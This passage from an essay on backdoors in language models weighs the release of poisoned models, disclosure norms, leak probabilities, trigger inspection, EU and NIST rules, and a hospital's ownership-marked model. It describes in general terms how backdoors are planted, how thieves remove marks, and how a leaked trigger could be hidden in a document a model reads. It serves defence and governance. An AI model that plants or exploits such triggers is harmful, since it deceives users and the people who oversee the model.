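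*Phantom Transfer* (2026) follows similar reasoning. It releases four datasets, each labelled as poisoned with a description of its intended effect, but no backdoored weights. It argues that making people request access would achieve little because the attack is easy to reproduce. By contrast, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) announced the release of 105 model checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training. Researchers who build detectors need models like these, so a ban on releasing them would hurt defenders too. Clear labels would prevent most of the accidents and take almost no effort.

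Researchers also differ on whether to warn companies before publishing. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports sending an advance copy to the organisations behind many popular models. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) concludes that such warnings don't apply to its findings, because it found no flaw in a specific product. That is fair for a general weakness in training methods, which no single company can fix. But a researcher who learns how to trigger the ownership mark in one company's model can warn that company.

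Conferences leave much of this to the researchers' judgement. *Lethe* cites the ethics guidelines of USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, as its reason for withholding some material. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks whether a paper conforms "in every respect" to its code of ethics. Researchers who answer no should explain why, and "N/A" means they haven't reviewed the code. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a paper on backdoor vulnerabilities, answers yes and points to its discussion of dual-use risks and a proposed defence. On Hugging Face, uploaders can require people to request access. They also write their own model descriptions, so a warning usually appears only if the uploader adds one.

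A reasonable minimum would be for every paper that plants a backdoor to say where the altered models are now, label any it releases as backdoored, and discuss misuse. Papers on protective uses should do this too, since their techniques are largely the same as those used in attacks.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most important safeguard is to choose a planted behaviour that does little harm, because that still protects people after the trigger leaks. *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French language models, contains planted triggers that switch the output to another language. These triggers were publicly disclosed so that others could study them, and they worked over 98% of the time in the two larger models. The training data for *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, includes a few examples teaching harmless behaviours that later training could easily overwrite, and these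 examples are public.

An ownership mark that triggers a harmless response often gives weaker evidence of ownership, as with the marks that keep a model's answers correct. Whether a response is harmless also depends on the setting. A sudden switch to French is harmless in a laboratory, but it could make a patient's discharge instructions unreadable. Designers of marks don't usually mean this kind of harm when they discuss harmlessness. Nasery and colleagues list five standard criteria for a good mark. The one named "harmlessness" only requires that the mark not make the model worse at its normal tasks, and none of the five covers what a stranger could do with a leaked trigger.

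Limiting the number of key holders makes a leak less likely. If each of n people independently has a probability p of leaking the trigger in any year, the chance of a leak within y years is

$$
P(\text{leak}) = 1-(1-p)^{ny}.
$$

If each person who knows the secret trigger has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of a leak within five years is about 40% with ten people and about 10% with two. The owner can also use cryptography to split the trigger into three shares, so that any two recover it but one alone reveals nothing. If a different person holds each share, the chance that at least two shares leak within five years is about 0.7%. Splitting the trigger makes each test slower to arrange, and it doesn't keep the trigger secret once the owner uses it, because whoever runs the suspect model can then read it.

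Replacing a leaked trigger is harder than changing a password because the old trigger still works in every copy of the model that people have already downloaded. The owner therefore has to release a new version, and should tell users the leaked trigger so they can filter it out of their inputs. The owner can also plant several sets of triggers in advance and stop relying on a set after revealing it, as Adi and colleagues suggested for ownership marks.

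A removal procedure protects users from a trigger that nobody needs any more. Li and colleagues want beneficial triggers to survive accidental overwriting while still allowing deliberate removal "under explicit update procedures and governance". A company can achieve both for a style or access trigger on its own servers. For an ownership mark, the two goals nearly contradict each other, because a thief could follow the same published procedure. The owner can instead keep an unmarked copy and supply it to customers who have good reason to want one. An expiry date is also hard to enforce, because a downloaded model has no reliable clock. The short-lived backdoors used in federated learning fade only because training continues.

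Labels are easy to add, but they appear on the download page while the backdoor is in the weights, so somebody who fine-tunes the model and uploads the result may leave the warning out. Platforms could reduce this problem by automatically copying the label to any model whose uploader names the original. The licence for the *LLM Forensics* tools is similarly limited, because it restrains honest users but not criminals.

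### Checking a model against a declared list

Li and colleagues call for tools that find the triggers in a model, check that they match declared policies and detect unauthorised ones. Suppose an owner gives an inspector a sealed list D of declared triggers. The inspector scans the model before opening the list and finds a set F. Anything in F but not in D needs an explanation. The inspector can also calculate

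$$
\text{share of declared triggers found}=\frac{|D\cap F|}{|D|},
$$

where the vertical bars mean the number of triggers in a set. This shows how far to trust the scan. If it found only three of ten declared triggers, the fact that it found nothing else means little. If it found all ten, the result is more reassuring, although an attacker may have planted a backdoor in a way that the scanner handles less well.

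The inspector can then test what each declared trigger does, which is much easier than finding the trigger. The check takes time and money, and it reveals the triggers to one more party. It also can't prove that the list is complete, because some backdoors are undetectable even to an inspector with all the weights, as Bogdanov and colleagues showed.

### Should owners announce their marks?

A thief who suspects that a model is marked will try to remove or suppress the mark, so owners have reason to keep it secret. But users have reason to object, because they can't consent to a behaviour they don't know about and may mistake a planted response for a fault or an attack.

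Keeping a mark's existence secret probably protects it less than owners hope. Most of the marks that Nasery and colleagues attacked failed even though the thief didn't know the triggers. Some of the attacks can also be applied to every reply, and they usually reduce the model's performance by no more than about a tenth. A cautious thief could therefore use them without knowing whether the model has a mark, and would learn very little from an announcement that it does.

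Announcing a mark could matter more to a careless thief, who might not otherwise think to look for one. But it might also deter people from copying the model at all. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that backdoors in marked benchmarks deter cheating even if a cheater can remove them, because removal adds expense and trouble. None of these works measures whether announcing a mark prevents more theft than it enables.

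To make a decision, users need to know that a trigger exists, what it could make the model do at worst, and who can activate it, but they don't need to know the trigger itself. The owner can describe the response in general terms and withhold its exact wording, which a thief could filter out. Sometimes triggers must also stay secret to protect other people, such as when the triggers are names removed from a model. The owner could still announce that the model treats some names as "human".

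Even a public notice provides only limited consent. A company that downloads a model may read the notice, but its customers probably won't. In practice the company decides for them, so it has to know enough to judge the risk.

### Would a third party resolve the dispute?

To check what the trigger does, the third party needs both the trigger and the planted response. If the owner lodges only a hash, the kind of commitment that model owners already need for ownership disputes, the third party can confirm its date but not what the trigger does.

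The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has a comparable arrangement for safety reports. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full model reports, redacted only where national security law requires it. If they need to publish a summary, they can leave out details that would weaken safety or security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. An owner could likewise give an inspector the full details of a planted trigger and the public a general description.

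Having owners disclose their triggers to a third-party office would resolve much of the dispute, as long as the public description mentions that a trigger exists. Otherwise, users still can't consent. The office would also become a target, because a break-in would expose every trigger it stores. To reduce that risk, it could keep only hashes after each inspection, or hold only one share of each secret. The office can inspect only what owners declare, so a dishonest owner could leave a trigger out.

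### What official texts say

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks for NIST, the US standards agency. Its index lists backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation and, for generative AI, also as a privacy compromise. The index has no entry for protective backdoors, which is unsurprising in a catalogue of attacks. Both the NIST guidance and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) are voluntary. The UK code names data poisoning among the security risks that distinguish AI from other software.

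Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The code of practice adds detail for general-purpose models, but the European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced ones.

Those companies must update their model report if a change materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Adding a trigger that unlocks dangerous knowledge might well count as such a change, but adding an ordinary ownership mark probably wouldn't. The companies must also keep a detailed description of their safety measures for at least ten years and show it to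 the AI Office on request. The description would presumably have to include any backdoor planted for safety, such as the secret prefix in BackdoorAlign.

NIST's index, Article 15 and these reporting rules do not distinguish protective backdoors from hostile ones. Under them, a photographer who marks her pictures and a criminal who sabotages a dataset are both poisoning data. Classifying backdoors by method makes sense for security because an inspector can't see why someone planted one. If lawmakers want to treat protective uses separately, they could do so based on whether the person who planted the backdoor declared it beforehand, which an inspector can verify. Data owners would need a sealed declaration, since a public one would prompt developers to search for the marked examples and delete them.

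### A hospital's marked model

Suppose a hospital trains a language model to summarise patient notes and gives copies to six partner hospitals. It plants a different ownership mark in each copy so that, if one appears online, it can tell which partner's copy it was.

The rules should first ban any mark that changes medical content. Even a statistical habit in word choice, which is less obviously dangerous than a false answer, can spread beyond its intended topic. Nasery and colleagues tested a mark intended only for healthcare questions. When they gave the marked model a single common English word to continue, close to 35% of the texts it wrote showed the mark at a level that chance would produce 1% of the time. In a hospital, a habit like that could affect the wording of almost any note.

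It would be better for the trigger to leave the summary intact and add one irrelevant sentence at the end. A thief could suppress this evidence more easily, by cutting the last sentence from every reply. The hospital accepts this because a leaked trigger would then cause confusion rather than a missed allergy. The hospital also has to test how often the sentence appears by accident. At the rate measured for DNF, a hospital summarising 2,000 notes a day would see it about four times a week, which is too often for busy staff.

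The page that accompanies each copy could carry this notice:

> This model contains an ownership mark. Certain secret phrases make it add one sentence, unrelated to patient care, after its normal summary. No clinical staff know the phrases. Please report any unexpected sentence. Partners may ask for an unmarked copy.

The hospital's lawyers, its research office and an outside escrow firm each hold one share of the secret. The hospital also files a dated commitment to the triggers and responses. Before release, an independent inspector scans each copy, opens the sealed list, and compares summaries of the same notes with and without the triggers. The inspector looks especially for omissions, because a missing drug dose is harder to notice than an extra sentence.

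If a trigger leaks, a stranger could hide it in a referral letter that the model will summarise. The hospital would tell the affected partner the phrase so that the partner's software can delete it from incoming documents. It would then supply a copy of the model with a new mark. The other five partners have different triggers, so they don't need to change anything.

The safety and security chapter of the EU code wouldn't cover the hospital, because it applies only to the few companies making the most advanced models. Article 15 would apply only if the law classed the system as high-risk. Most of these safeguards would therefore depend on the hospital's own policy and its contracts with its partners. A partner that doesn't want a hidden trigger near its patients can take the unmarked copy. If that copy leaks, the hospital won't have a mark to trace it by. But if every other copy, including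 the hospital's own, is marked, the missing mark would point to that partner, unless somebody had removed the mark from another copy.
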